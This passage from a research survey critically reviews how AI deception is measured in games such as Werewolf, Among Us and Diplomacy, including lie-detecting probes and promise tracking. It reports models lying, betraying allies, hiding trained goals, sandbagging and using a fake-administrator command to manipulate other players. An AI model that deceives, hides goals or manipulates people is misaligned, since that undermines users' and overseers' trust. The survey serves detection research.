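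Differences were clearer when three raters, who did not know the speakers' roles, read 392 whole statements and scored them on scales from 0 to 3. After the same adjustments, wolves scored 0.42 points higher for over-explaining and 0.32 higher for presenting themselves as trustworthy. Wolves may face more accusations, which would lead to longer defenses even when a particular answer is true. These results describe how models talk when playing wolves, but they don't isolate lying, because Cui and colleagues did not check whether any statement was true.

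### What impostors do

Players can also deceive without speaking. In MineAmongUs, the three-dimensional game from *Lies We Can See*, two impostors play against six crewmates. The researchers annotated 48 games by hand and identified 23 deceptive acts, such as pretending to do a task or inventing an alibi. A language model then labeled another 192 games. For some of these acts, the table shows how strongly the number of occurrences in a game correlated with an impostor win.

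| Act | Kind | Correlation with winning |
|---|---|---|
| Killing when no witness is near | Action | +0.43 |
| Fleeing after a kill | Action | +0.41 |
| Leaving a body unreported | Action | +0.27 |
| Using another player's words against them | Speech | +0.21 |
| Answering an accusation with another | Speech | +0.16 |
| Inventing an alibi | Speech | −0.02 |
| Pretending to do a task | Action | −0.07 |

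*Lies We Can See* concludes that non-verbal deception contributes more to winning than verbal deception does. However, the strongest correlations are partly built into the rules. Unless the impostors wait for the time limit, they win by reducing the six crewmates to two, and a game with more kills offers more chances to kill unseen and flee. Killing unseen also hides information without necessarily making anyone believe something false. The paper acknowledges that some of the behavior it labels as deception may just be good play.

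Speech also had little chance to affect these games, because an impostor gains little from a convincing alibi when the crew seldom ejects the right player. The crew won 105 of the 192 games, only seven of them by voting out the impostors and the other 98 by finishing their tasks.

A second experiment compared 12 models. The three most successful impostors pretended to do a task 12.6 times per game, compared with 1.9 times for the three least successful. The gap is large, but it comes from six models, and in the first experiment pretending to do tasks was almost uncorrelated with winning. The successful models also didn't all play the same way. Google's two best impostors relied mainly on blending in, while Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5, which came second, relied more on false statements.

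### How far to trust model judges

Many of these results depend on a language model's labels, which researchers usually check against human ones. In a sample of 50 statements, Milkowski and Weninger found that Gemini agreed with human coders on the type of deception 86% of the time, while the two human coders agreed with each other 73% of the time. Gemini may still be no more reliable than people, because raw agreement can be misleading when one label is much more common than the others. If two coders each chose equivocation 91% of the time, they would agree on about 84% of statements by chance alone. The human coders must have used a more varied mix of labels, but we can't tell how varied from the agreement rates.

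Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In *Lies We Can See*, the two human annotators had a kappa of 0.79. The figure for the judge and the humans was 0.71, which the paper calls a kappa in one place and a rank correlation in another. On either reading, the judge's agreement with the humans was fairly close to their agreement with each other.

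Gemini gave 87.2% of the statements in Milkowski and Weninger's games the same label in three separate runs, but this consistency doesn't show that the labels are accurate, because a judge can make the same mistake every time. Agreement between two different judges is a harder test, and Gemini and ChatGPT agreed on only 64% of the sample.

Judges are less accurate when they have to infer a hidden fact. Cui and colleagues gave five models single statements, along with a few labeled examples, and asked whether each speaker was a wolf or a villager. The models were right between 60.8% and 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

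Language-model judges do best at narrow tasks. In *QUACK*, the language model only extracts claims, and code checks whether they are true. A human reviewer checked 200 of these claims and found both the extraction and the verdict correct for 199. Even so, replacing GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 as the extractor raised the number of claims from 60.4 to 71.6 per game. Evaluators should therefore give the judge as little to decide as possible and use a second judge to see which results change.

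### Measuring what the others believe

None of these methods shows whether a deception worked. In the AmongUs-X benchmark, Mirakhor tries to measure this by asking players before and after each meeting what they believe. The benchmark covers 21 models and 8,718 games. One model played every seat in 1,920 of them, while in the other 6,798 one model played the crew and another played the impostors. Each game had four or five crewmates and one or two impostors.

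Before anyone speaks in a meeting, the harness prompts each living player for the probability that each of the others is an impostor. It repeats the prompt after the discussion, just before the vote. The probabilities don't have to add up to 1, since there may be two impostors. Players also state how likely they are to vote for each player or to abstain. Only discussion takes place between the two sets of questions, so it should account for any change in the answers.

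A second method uses a model's next-word probabilities instead of the numbers it states. The harness asks the model, for example, whether Red is the impostor, then divides the probability that the next word is "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". This works only for the 11 models with public weights, because the providers of the others don't release these probabilities.

Suppose Ivan is the only impostor and has killed one of four crewmates. Nora, Omar and Pia are still alive, and the table shows how likely each thinks it is that Ivan is the impostor.

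| Crewmate | Before the discussion | After the discussion | Before minus after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Omar | 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| Pia | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

Ivan's "deceptive efficacy" is the average of the last column, (−0.3 + 0.1 − 0.1)/3 = −0.1. A positive score means the crew became less suspicious of the impostor. Ivan made Omar less suspicious, but his negative score means the crew became more suspicious on average.

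Detection skill is 1 minus the average squared error of a player's suspicions, where the correct answer is 1 for an impostor and 0 for a crewmate. If Nora ends the meeting with probabilities of 0.5 for Ivan, 0.1 for Omar and 0.2 for Pia, her average squared error is (0.25 + 0.01 + 0.04)/3 = 0.10, and her detection skill is 0.90.

Alibi grounding is the number of rooms a player both visited and mentioned, divided by the number it visited or mentioned. If Ivan visited Electrical, Storage and Admin but mentions Admin and Medbay, he scores 1/4. An honest player who mentions two of the five rooms she visited scores only 2/5, so a low score doesn't necessarily indicate a lie.

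Ivan can still win this game. Suppose he and Omar vote for Pia, Nora votes for Ivan, and Pia abstains. The crew ejects Pia, and Ivan then kills Nora, which leaves one impostor and one crewmate. AmongUs-X also measures this kind of success with objective viability. This is the harmonic mean of the share of crewmates the impostor killed, here 2/4, and the share of the game it survived, here 1, which gives 2 × 0.5 × 1/(0.5 + 1) = 0.67.

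The remaining measures cover how much each player's beliefs change, whether teammates agree on a target, how well they coordinate without private messages, and how far the group's voting intentions move. The last, social influence, excludes the player's own vote but doesn't isolate the effect of what that player said, so a player who stayed silent could score almost as high as the one who persuaded everybody.

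### Ratings and deception in AmongUs-X

In games where the same model played every seat, all 21 models had negative deceptive efficacy, ranging from −0.005 to −0.167. On average, meetings made the crew more suspicious of the impostors. Mirakhor then examined whether ratings from the games between different models reflect skill at detecting or deceiving. The table shows the correlations across 20 models for three rating methods.

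| Rating method | Majority-side rating and detection | Impostor rating and deceptive efficacy | Impostor rating and objective viability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based directly on win rates | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| TrueSkill | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

With the simplest method, detection skill has a correlation of 0.81 with majority-side ratings and accounts for about 66% of their variation. Deceptive efficacy has a correlation of 0.22 with impostor ratings and accounts for about 5% of their variation. The 95% interval for the 0.22 runs from −0.10 to 0.42, so there may be no relationship. The 0.81 depends on the method and falls by almost half with the other two, but impostor ratings don't correlate well with deceptive efficacy under any of the three.

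The number of impostors also strongly affected the results. When one model played every seat, crews won more than 92% of games against one impostor. Against two impostors, they won 46% with four crewmates and 65% with five.

Mirakhor concludes that impostors win by killing and surviving rather than by deceiving anyone. The claim about deception goes too far, because evidence from the crew can also raise suspicion during a meeting. Suppose suspicion of an impostor would have risen by 0.4 if it had said nothing, but its alibi limited the rise to 0.1. The alibi worked, but the impostor still scores −0.1 because suspicion rose overall. A fairer test would replay the same meeting with the impostor silent and measure the difference in suspicion.

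The harness also both prompts impostors to lie and exposes their lies. After each kill, it gives the impostor a false alibi and a choice of three prepared lies, and it rejects statements that would give the impostor away. With this filter on, the share of impostor statements containing a deceptive alibi rose from 17.8% to 54.6%. But the harness also checks claims about locations against its records, and when a claim is contradicted, it adds "LIE DETECTED" to listeners' prompts. An impostor that follows its instructions may therefore have its lie exposed automatically, which could account for much of the negative result.

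The claim that detection is "solved" is also doubtful. A crewmate who knew nothing could give every other player the same probability of being an impostor, equal to the share of impostors among them. In games with two impostors, this would give a detection skill of about 0.76 with four crewmates and 0.78 with five. The models averaged 0.75 and 0.78. They did better than this baseline only in games with one impostor, where they scored 0.87 and 0.88 compared with 0.81 and 0.84 for the baseline.

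The stated probabilities also may not be reliable as literal values. Mirakhor reports an average error of only about one percentage point in games between different models. But in the supporting table, only about 2% of the players that most models rated were impostors, even though every crewmate faces at least one impostor among at most six other players. In games with a single model, the average error was 10.6 points for stated probabilities and 27.3 for those based on "yes" and "no". The direction of a change in suspicion is therefore more reliable than its size.

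### Do stronger models deceive better?

Earlier work suggested that more capable models are better at deception. In O'Gara's *Hoodwinked*, the more advanced model was usually the better killer, and Golechha and Garriga-Alonso concluded from their Among Us ratings that frontier models were improving faster at deception than at detection. Agarwal and colleagues hypothesized the same but didn't compare weaker and stronger models, so their experiment can't test it.

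By contrast, AmongUs-X (Mirakhor) found that larger models were better at detection but not at deception. When each model played every seat, average detection skill rose from 0.80 for open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters to 0.83 for those with 26 to 70 billion, while deceptive efficacy fell from −0.05 to −0.10.

These games are a poor test of that claim because a stronger model's impostors also faced a stronger crew. Across the 21 models, detection skill and deceptive efficacy had a correlation of −0.75, as would be expected if good detectors lower any impostor's score. Mirakhor found that deceptive efficacy also did not improve with model size in games between different open models. But the tournament included only 74 of the 380 possible pairings of one model's crew with another model's impostors, so the impostors did not all face the same crews.

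General ability may explain some of the earlier results. Across the 12 models in *Lies We Can See*, win rates as impostor and as crewmate correlated at 0.71, so the models that won more as impostors tended to be better players overall. AmongUs-X gives good reason not to treat impostor win rates as evidence that stronger models deceive better, but it doesn't show that stronger models are no better at deception. It also predates GPT-6 Astra, which deceived a village with a true accusation in Patel's Blood on the Clocktower game. A fair comparison would have every model play the impostor against the same crews, without prepared lies or automatic warnings, and compare each meeting with a replay in which the impostor stays silent.

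### A player who wants to look guilty

Even an accurate measure of suspicion doesn't show whether players understand one another's goals. In ordinary Werewolf, villagers can do well by voting out whoever looks most suspicious. *Triadic Werewolf* defeats this strategy by adding a jester, who wins only by getting voted out. It builds on the *WOLF* harness and has ten players: six villagers, a doctor, two werewolves and the jester. It has no seer, because reliable information about roles would make suspicious behavior less important.

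If Farid contradicts himself and argues with everyone, he may be a careless werewolf, the jester or a confused villager. Villagers should vote him out only if he is a werewolf. If he isn't one, the werewolves know it, so they should consider whether he is the jester before they join a vote against him. The jester has to look guilty to the villagers without acting so strangely that anyone realizes he is pretending.

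Across 60 games with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, the jester won 55%, the villagers 37% and the werewolves 8%. The abstract reports a jester win rate of 60% to 70%, higher than this combined result. In a separate comparison using GPT-4.1, villagers won 35% of games with a jester and all 11 games without one.

The paper attributes this drop to a failure to reason about the goals of a third side. Some of it would happen to any group of villagers, since the jester gives them another way to lose and makes suspicious behavior less informative. The werewolves' votes are better evidence of the failure. GPT-4.1's werewolves helped vote out the jester on the first day in 60% to 70% of games, which lost them the game. A werewolf voting at random among the eight players outside its team would choose the jester one time in eight. Joining a vote against a suspicious outsider is good play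 in ordinary Werewolf, and the models apparently kept doing it after the rules changed.

A jester also changes how an evaluator has to measure beliefs. A single suspicion score can't distinguish a player who thinks Farid is a werewolf from one who has recognized him as the jester, so the harness should ask about each role separately. It should also score the jester differently, because the AmongUs-X formula would give a strongly negative deception score to a jester who fools the whole village, since the jester succeeds by raising suspicion.

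## Detecting deception from a model's internal activity

When an impostor lies about where it was, the other players can judge only its words and movements. Researchers who have the model's weights can also look at its activations, the thousands of numbers that each layer computes for every token. If these numbers differ between lies and honest statements, a detector could catch even a convincing lie. Training such a detector takes many statements labeled true or false, which are easy to get from game logs because the logs record each player's role and what it knew.

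### Training a probe on Phi-4

In *Among Us*, the study that rated models as impostors and crewmates, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also trained probes on Phi-4, an open Microsoft model with 40 layers. They used texts labeled honest or dishonest and set aside a fifth for testing. They ran each text through Phi-4 and saved the 5,120 activations after layer 20 for each of the last ten tokens.

Logistic regression then set a weight for each of the 5,120 numbers. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the sum *s* into a probability of dishonesty, 1/(1 + e<sup>−s</sup>). A sum of 0 gives 50%, and a sum of 2 gives 88%. Training leaves Phi-4 unchanged and adjusts the probe's weights until dishonest texts get high probabilities and honest texts get low ones.

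Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tested probes on Among Us transcripts, including some that were not trained on the game. One was trained on factual questions with prewritten right and wrong answers, preceded by an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest. Another was trained on RepEng, an existing set of contrasting examples. They checked the probes against labels from GPT-4o-mini, which scored every move for lying, meaning factual falsehood, and for deception, meaning any attempt to mislead.

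They report the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest statement, with ties counting as half. Suppose a probe gives two lies scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest statements scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The lie has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest statement, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every lie above every honest statement gives 1.

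The RepEng probe reached 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception, which is remarkable for a probe trained on unrelated text.

### Detecting the impostor instead of the lie

These scores may be less impressive than they look. Nearly all the deception in the game comes from impostors, so the deception label is closely correlated with the impostor role, as Golechha and Garriga-Alonso note. The system prompt states each player's role, so Phi-4's activations probably contain that information whether or not the player is lying. GPT-4o-mini was also given each player's role when it assigned the labels, which could have strengthened the correlation.

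The lying label is better because it counts an impostor's true statements as honest, but it doesn't remove the problem. Suppose impostors make 100 statements, 60 of them lies, and crewmates make 250 statements, all honest. A detector that uses only the speaker's role gives every impostor statement a 1 and every crewmate statement a 0. Each lie outranks the 250 honest crewmate statements and ties with the 40 honest impostor statements, for an AUROC of (250 + 40/2)/290, or 0.93. If the deception label covered everything impostors said, the same detector would score 1. A detector could therefore produce results very close to 0.94 and 0.99 without detecting lying itself.

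Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their probes might work for uninteresting reasons, such as recognizing words associated with impostors. They kept the prompts simple and published the probe's score for each token. These scores showed that the probe also reacted to harmless uses of words like "suspicion".

The researchers also found that probes trained on deliberate dishonesty did badly on right and wrong answers to factual questions when there was no instruction to pretend. They suggest that Phi-4 wasn't trying to deceive anyone in these cases. When they gave it the beginning of a false answer about crossing one's eyes for too long, it finished by saying that the eyes would get tired and sore. So the probes don't simply flag false sentences, but they could still be detecting an assigned dishonest role, which "pretend you're dishonest" and "you are an Impostor" have in common.

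The most direct control is to compare statements by players in the same role. A lie detector should give an impostor's lies higher scores than the same impostor's honest statements, and should also catch a crewmate who lies. *Telling FIBS* has the data for this test, with 1,616 Among Us statements in each of four groups: honest crewmates, lying crewmates, honest impostors and lying impostors. A similar Werewolf collection has 1,673 in each group. The paper uses both collections to train probes, but its main results come from other settings and include no separate scores for the four groups.

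Even these data need care, because the crewmates' lies all came from instructed models, and text written under instruction may have a recognizable style. In the Among Us collection, 1,303 of the honest impostor statements also came from instructed models, so instructed text appears among both lies and truths. In the Werewolf collection, only the lying villagers were instructed, so a probe could learn to detect the instruction's effect on the text instead of the lie.

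A stricter control would keep the words the same. A researcher could run the statement "I was in Storage" through the model four times, varying the speaker's role and whether the game log places the speaker in Storage. A role detector's score would change with the role, and a lie detector's with the logged location. In a related experiment on Chinese Werewolf, Cui and colleagues had six models write speeches for 200 points in recorded games, once as a villager and twice as a wolf with different instructions. But they point out that the speaker's goal changed along with its role, and they didn't test a probe. No known study has run either control on a probe in one of these games.

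### Sparse autoencoder features

A probe needs labeled examples, and its 5,120 weights don't show what it has found. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to break activations down into more understandable parts. It learns a set of features, often tens of thousands, and rebuilds each activation from the few that are active at that moment. A language model then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it, such as "acts of deception and dishonesty". Researchers can also turn a feature up or down while the original model runs, which is called steering. When Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

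Golechha and Garriga-Alonso looked for the features that differed most between honest and dishonest answers to factual questions, then tested how well each one separated impostors from crewmates. The table shows some of the ten features they report.

| Feature label | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud, or deceptive behavior | 0.675 |
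| The assistant is being transparent about its limitations and uncertainties | 0.500 |
| Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

The role problem is worse here than with the probes, because this test uses the role as the correct answer. Four of the ten features scored exactly 0.500, the score a feature would get if it never activated and so tied on every pair. The last feature was more active for crewmates than for impostors, perhaps because crewmates spend more time discussing whether others are lying.

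Steering with the best features did not make Llama 3.3 70B more honest when it played as an impostor. Small adjustments did not change how it played, and large ones made it produce garbled text about how honest it was.

### Features that stay silent during a lie

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) looked at features during a single, unmistakable lie. In a game based on Secret Hitler, the prompt gives the model a prewritten record of five rounds and assigns it the role of secret fascist leader, who wins if elected president. Two players then demand to know whether it is a liberal. The rules prohibit lying, but nobody enforces them. All 38 models tested lied at least once, although each had few trials and the prompt told them to play "ruthlessly to win". The researchers acknowledge that, because of this wording, they cannot claim the lies were spontaneous.

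They then searched Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, for features with labels about deception. Features labeled "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech", among others, stayed inactive during most of the lies. Only one feature, about secrecy, activated reliably.

Steering also mostly failed. In a version of the game with snails and slugs in place of liberals and fascists, the researchers adjusted more than 100 features in Llama 3.3 70B. When playing the slug leader, the model kept claiming to be a snail, even with the "tactical deception and misdirection methods" feature turned all the way down. Turning down a banana feature with the same tool did stop the model from mentioning bananas. Suppressing three features together occasionally prevented the lie, but it also badly damaged the model's writing. Turning up a feature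 about people falling for trickery could make the model lie when it otherwise would not.

The two studies agree about steering, which both tried on Llama 3.3 70B, but they differ on detection, partly because they chose features differently. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso picked features by how they behaved on honest and dishonest answers. DeLeeuw and colleagues searched feature labels for words like "deception" and "falsehood". A label describes the texts that activate a feature most. These may be texts about deception, such as a news story on fraud, that have little in common with a model telling a lie. Searching for such words could also miss a feature about promoting honesty, which was the best detector in Among Us.

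The studies also tested different things. In Among Us, a feature could score well even if it responded only to the player's role. In Secret Agenda, every speaker was the hidden leader and almost every speech was a lie, so there was little honest behavior for comparison. Four of the ten features in Among Us apparently did not activate either, so the results are more similar than they appear from the headline numbers. The models also differed, so measuring how much each difference matters would require testing the same features on the same statements.

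DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success in a second setting, in which a model acting as a stock trader could make an illegal insider trade. They could separate responses that made the trade from refusals by ignoring labels and looking at all the features together. But the features that differed most included "financial trading transactions" and "quantity fields in structured data". These features describe what a trade order looks like, so the separation may have nothing to do with dishonesty.

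Steering one feature may fail because the relevant information is spread out. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly found a direction in a model's activations that separated deceptive from honest responses, removed it and looked for another. They found about 20 such directions in one small model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. If a model uses many of them, suppressing one would leave the rest intact, but it may not use them all. When Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on different small samples of the same data, the probes pointed in different directions but worked equally well, because activations consist of thousands of numbers and can be separated into two groups in many ways. A direction can therefore be good for detecting lies without playing any part in producing them, in which case steering along it would not help.

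### New kinds of lies

A probe is useful outside its training data only if it can detect kinds of lies that were not in that data. Research from 2026 gives mixed results on whether probes can do this.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight existing probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came under the same character prompt. This is close to the missing control in Among Us, since it compares statements while holding the role constant. The probes often responded to whether the model was following its instructions, or to how likely the answer was, because both had coincided with truth in their training data. An impostor who lies is also following instructions, so the same flaw could raise a probe's score in the game.

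In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared lies that a model is prompted to tell with lies learned through training. For the second kind, they trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something. One version, for example, believes that the user is female, chooses feminine word forms when it translates into French, and denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The belief appears in its private reasoning, which is good evidence that the denial is a lie.

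The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. Two kinds of probe and a method based on the model's word probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that models were prompted to tell, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on lies they were trained to tell. A language model that read the models' private reasoning scored 0.82. The comparison favors this method because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

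Cooney and colleagues also found a mistake in an influential 2025 result from Apollo Research, whose probe had reportedly caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. After they corrected how the released code set the threshold for calling something a lie, the figure fell to 73.2%. The error would not have shown up in the AUROC, which depends only on how the detector ranks statements. Anyone who plans to act on a probe's output should therefore also report how many lies it catches at a fixed rate of false alarms, with a threshold chosen on separate data.

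More varied training seems to help. The probes in *Telling FIBS* were trained on 152,980 transcripts of 28 kinds, including the two games. To test a statement, the researchers add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in "Yes" and then "No" as the answer, and compare the probe's two scores. They tried this on eight models trained to deceive, seven from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that hid a belief about gender, and 0.63 for one trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose.

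These scores are much more encouraging, but they aren't directly comparable with Cooney and colleagues' balanced accuracy. The test also kept only lies that a monitor had recognized from the model's private reasoning, which may have removed the harder cases. A simpler method, using the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No", did just as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe.

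The probe's results on the eighth liar depended heavily on which type of user the model was talking to. The researchers trained this model to steer business customers toward a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, while treating free users normally. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 94% of the denials to business customers but flagged only 2% of the denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the hidden goal when it talks to free users. If so, a probe could miss a goal that is inactive during the test.

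*Telling FIBS* also limits its target to statements the model believes are false, and it removed misleading but true statements from its Among Us data. A probe like this, with access to GPT-6 Astra's activations, might have caught the Demon's claim to be the Investigator in the Blood on the Clocktower game that Patel describes. The probe was not designed to catch the true accusation against the Baron, which made the village believe that claim.

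## Promises and betrayal in negotiation games

Anyone with the record of a game can check whether a player kept its word, whereas a probe requires access to the model's activations. In Diplomacy, a player who promises support must soon write an order that either provides it or doesn't. Finding out why a player broke a promise is harder, because the player may have planned to break it, made a mistake, or had a good reason to change its plans.

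### From a message to a broken promise

Duffy and colleagues automated this check with two GPT-4o judges. The first judge reads the messages that France, always the tracked player, sent during a negotiation. It marks any that contain a commitment, including implied ones that begin with "Let's" or "We should". It classifies each commitment as defensive (protecting the other player or not attacking it), neutrality (staying out of a conflict), offensive (joining an attack) or support (helping another player's units). It also records whether the promise is conditional, specific or general, and rates its own confidence. If there are several possible promises, the researchers keep the one with the highest confidence.

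The second judge compares this promise with the orders that immediately follow. France breaks a promise if it attacks a player it had agreed not to attack, supports someone else's attack on that player, or fails to give the help it offered. The judge also gives a reason for each broken promise: an immediate threat to France's survival, an unexpected opportunity, a long-term plan, or no visible strategy. But the main result is the share of promises broken, which counts a promise broken to survive the same as a planned betrayal.

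### France's offer to Italy

Duffy and colleagues describe a game of Diplomacy in which Kimi-K2 played France and Devstral-Small played Italy. In the fall of 1906, France demanded that Italy withdraw its armies from Tyrolia and Venice to Trieste and Rome. In return, France offered to move its own army from Piedmont to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarized zone in the Alps. It described the choice as "peace with a secure Italian boot" or war. Italy complied fully. France invaded anyway in the spring of 1908, and wrote in its private diary that moving the army from Tuscany to Rome would disrupt Italy's southern holdings.

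Taken literally, France's promise covered only one move and a conversation. France gave up little by moving to Tuscany, which borders Rome, and the move put its army in position for the later attack. The offer of peace was a much broader promise, and France broke it three turns later. The automatic tracker checks only the next set of orders, so it would probably have scored the 1906 promise as kept. It would have missed the invasion unless France had made Italy another promise in 1908.

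France's diary entry from 1908 shows what it wanted that year, but not whether it lied in 1906. The entry from 1906 could show whether it did, because the harness prompts players to record each turn whether they intend to keep their agreements. If that entry already included a plan to take Rome, the offer of peace was a lie by the traditional definition. If it described a lasting peace, France changed its mind later, and an evaluator would need to look at what happened in 1907. France would have had a fair reason to end the agreement if Italy had attacked, but not if Rome was merely undefended.

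### Separating betrayal from error

With the messages, the private notes and the orders, an evaluator can distinguish the most common explanations for a broken promise.

| Private intention | What happened next | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| To break the promise | The orders contradict it | Planned betrayal |
| To keep it | The player's reasoning cites a new threat or opportunity | Change of plan |
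| To keep it | The order was illegal or named the wrong province | Error |
| To keep it if the other player did its part | The other player did not | The promise no longer applied |

Duffy and colleagues' tracker does not use the private intentions, although the harness saves them. The second judge also has to decide from the sender's actions, but judging a conditional promise requires the recipient's orders as well.

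In *When Agents Lie*, a 2026 paper, each player writes a private plan every round, then publicly announces what it will do, and then acts. Three frontier models played six games of ten rounds each. When a player did something other than what it had announced, it had usually written that intention in its private plan. In the conditions with the most deception, this was true in more than 90% of cases. For GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, the figure was above 96% in two games, Diners and El Farol. In the standard version of Diners, a group splits a restaurant bill equally, so everyone is tempted to order something expensive. In El Farol, a bar is worth visiting only if it isn't crowded, so each player benefits if the others stay at home.

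These figures are good evidence that the models were not just forgetting their announcements. But they cover only broken announcements, so a model could score 96% and still break very few. *When Agents Lie* also found that a model's rate was not fixed.

Asking a model to write down privately whether it will keep an agreement may suggest that breaking it is a normal option, which would make the plan weaker evidence. A benchmark builder could test this by leaving the question out of half the games and comparing how often players break their promises with and without it.

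### How often four models broke their promises

Duffy and colleagues applied their tracker to eight games for each of four models. The table shows the percentage of promises each model broke. Duffy and colleagues report the overall rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi-K2. The other two are calculated from how often the model made each type of promise and how often it broke that type.

| Model | Defensive | Neutrality | Offensive | Support | All promises |
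|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9 | 10.4 | 59.8 | 65.8 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3 | 34.1 | 25.3 | 62.3 | 74.4 | about 44 |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7 | 23.2 | 78.1 | 76.0 | about 46 |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3 | 29.9 | 61.6 | 71.8 | 51.2 |

Part of the gap between Kimi-K2 and Gemini comes from the kinds of promises they made. Offensive promises, which every model broke more often than not, made up 47.9% of Kimi-K2's promises and a quarter of Gemini's. If Kimi-K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini but still broken each type at its own rate, it would have broken about 48% of them. Most of the gap therefore remains, and it comes from defensive and neutrality promises, since the two models broke offensive promises at almost the same rate.

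Duffy and colleagues note that all four models broke support and offensive promises most often, and suggest that the models understood which promises would limit their freedom most. A simpler explanation is that these promises are harder to carry out. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, and under the baseline prompts Mistral-Small's units held more than half the time. To keep a promise of support, a player has to choose a unit in the right place and name the ally's exact move, and the harness's list of legal moves leaves out support orders. For some of the 66% to 76% of support promises that went unfulfilled, the model probably tried and failed, or never worked out how to give the order.

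A builder could test this explanation by adding support for allies to the list of moves. If players then kept far more of their support promises, many of the earlier failures were errors. Until then, broken defensive promises are better evidence of betrayal, since a player rarely attacks a neighbor by accident. Kimi-K2 broke defensive promises at more than twice Gemini's rate.

The judges add further uncertainty. Duffy and colleagues checked them by having GPT-4o judge 50 messages at three temperature settings, which control how random its answers are. The answers agreed 84% of the time, but the Cohen's kappa of 0.5 implies 68% agreement by chance. All three judges were the same model, so they could make the same mistakes. Human labels for a few hundred promises would be a better check.

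Duffy and colleagues count only promises, so their rates cannot be compared with the 0.76% that Wongkamjan and colleagues found for Cicero's messages to people. That figure is a share of all messages, most of which contained no promise.

### Lies, apologies and reasons

A separate experiment tested how well lying wins over an enemy. Duffy and colleagues set up a position in 1920 in which all six other powers considered Turkey an enemy. The model playing Turkey had one negotiation phase to improve these relations, using a method the researchers assigned: reason, a sincere apology, a lie, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, or the fake administrator's command. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini each tried every method in 20 games, with Mistral-Small playing all the other powers. An attempt succeeded if a power rated Turkey as anything better than an enemy afterward. The fake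 administrator's command succeeded 31% of the time.

Lies succeeded 11% of the time. Lies and apologies both did markedly better than reason, empathy and fairness, whose results were consistent with no effect. Duffy and colleagues also write that the fake command succeeded about as often as the best ordinary method. If they are comparing averages over the three models, the best method must have been the apology, which succeeded much more often than lying.

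The experiment does not cleanly compare honesty with dishonesty, because a model instructed to apologize sincerely may not mean it, and an apology Turkey made only to escape an attack could be as deceptive as a lie. The recipients' ratings may not have affected their moves, since a power that upgrades Turkey from "enemy" to "unfriendly" can still invade it. Mistral-Small was the only recipient tested, and other models might be harder to fool.

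### Comparing model families

The best-known comparison of how different companies' models behave in Diplomacy came from earlier games run by Every (2025), a media and software company. Alex Duffy, the lead author of the later paper, built the system. Every ran dozens of games, each lasting up to 36 hours. Every's *AI Diplomacy* lists 18 models. Seven played at a time, and each could send up to five messages per negotiation.

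OpenAI's o3 stood out for its scheming. Playing Italy in one game, it told Germany for more than 40 game years that they were allies while arranging Germany's downfall. In another, it led a coalition against Germany, which seemed about to win, but secretly kept Germany from being eliminated and then won the game itself. Anthropic's Claude models chose peace even when it meant certain defeat. DeepSeek's R1 opened one game with an unprompted threat to burn a rival's fleet, and its manner changed with the country it played.

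Every concluded that the most successful models had learned to lie and betray. Its highlights show that o3 could keep up a false alliance over a long game, but not how often it did so or how often it won honestly. The later paper can't supply these figures because it did not apply its promise tracker to o3 or to any Claude model.

The later paper's one piece of evidence about Claude comes from the ratings that players gave one another. Almost every model rated its rivals as more hostile as it gained supply centers, but Claude Opus 4 did not. This fits Every's description of a model reluctant to turn on its partners, though the ratings don't measure whether it kept its promises.

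A chart shared online in September 2026 suggests that the pattern has since reversed. In it, Claude models lied and betrayed the most, while GPT-6 Astra won without doing either. Only the posts are available, with no published account of the method. Without the prompts, the number of games and the definition of a lie, readers can't tell whether Anthropic's models have changed or the test was different. The chart also wouldn't show that Astra is honest in general, since Astra misled a whole village in Patel's Blood on the Clocktower game.

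Deception rates in Kradle's *Four Bridges* ranged from 5% to 90% across four models. With so much variation within one game, it is unwise to call language models in general honest or dishonest players based on one or two of them.

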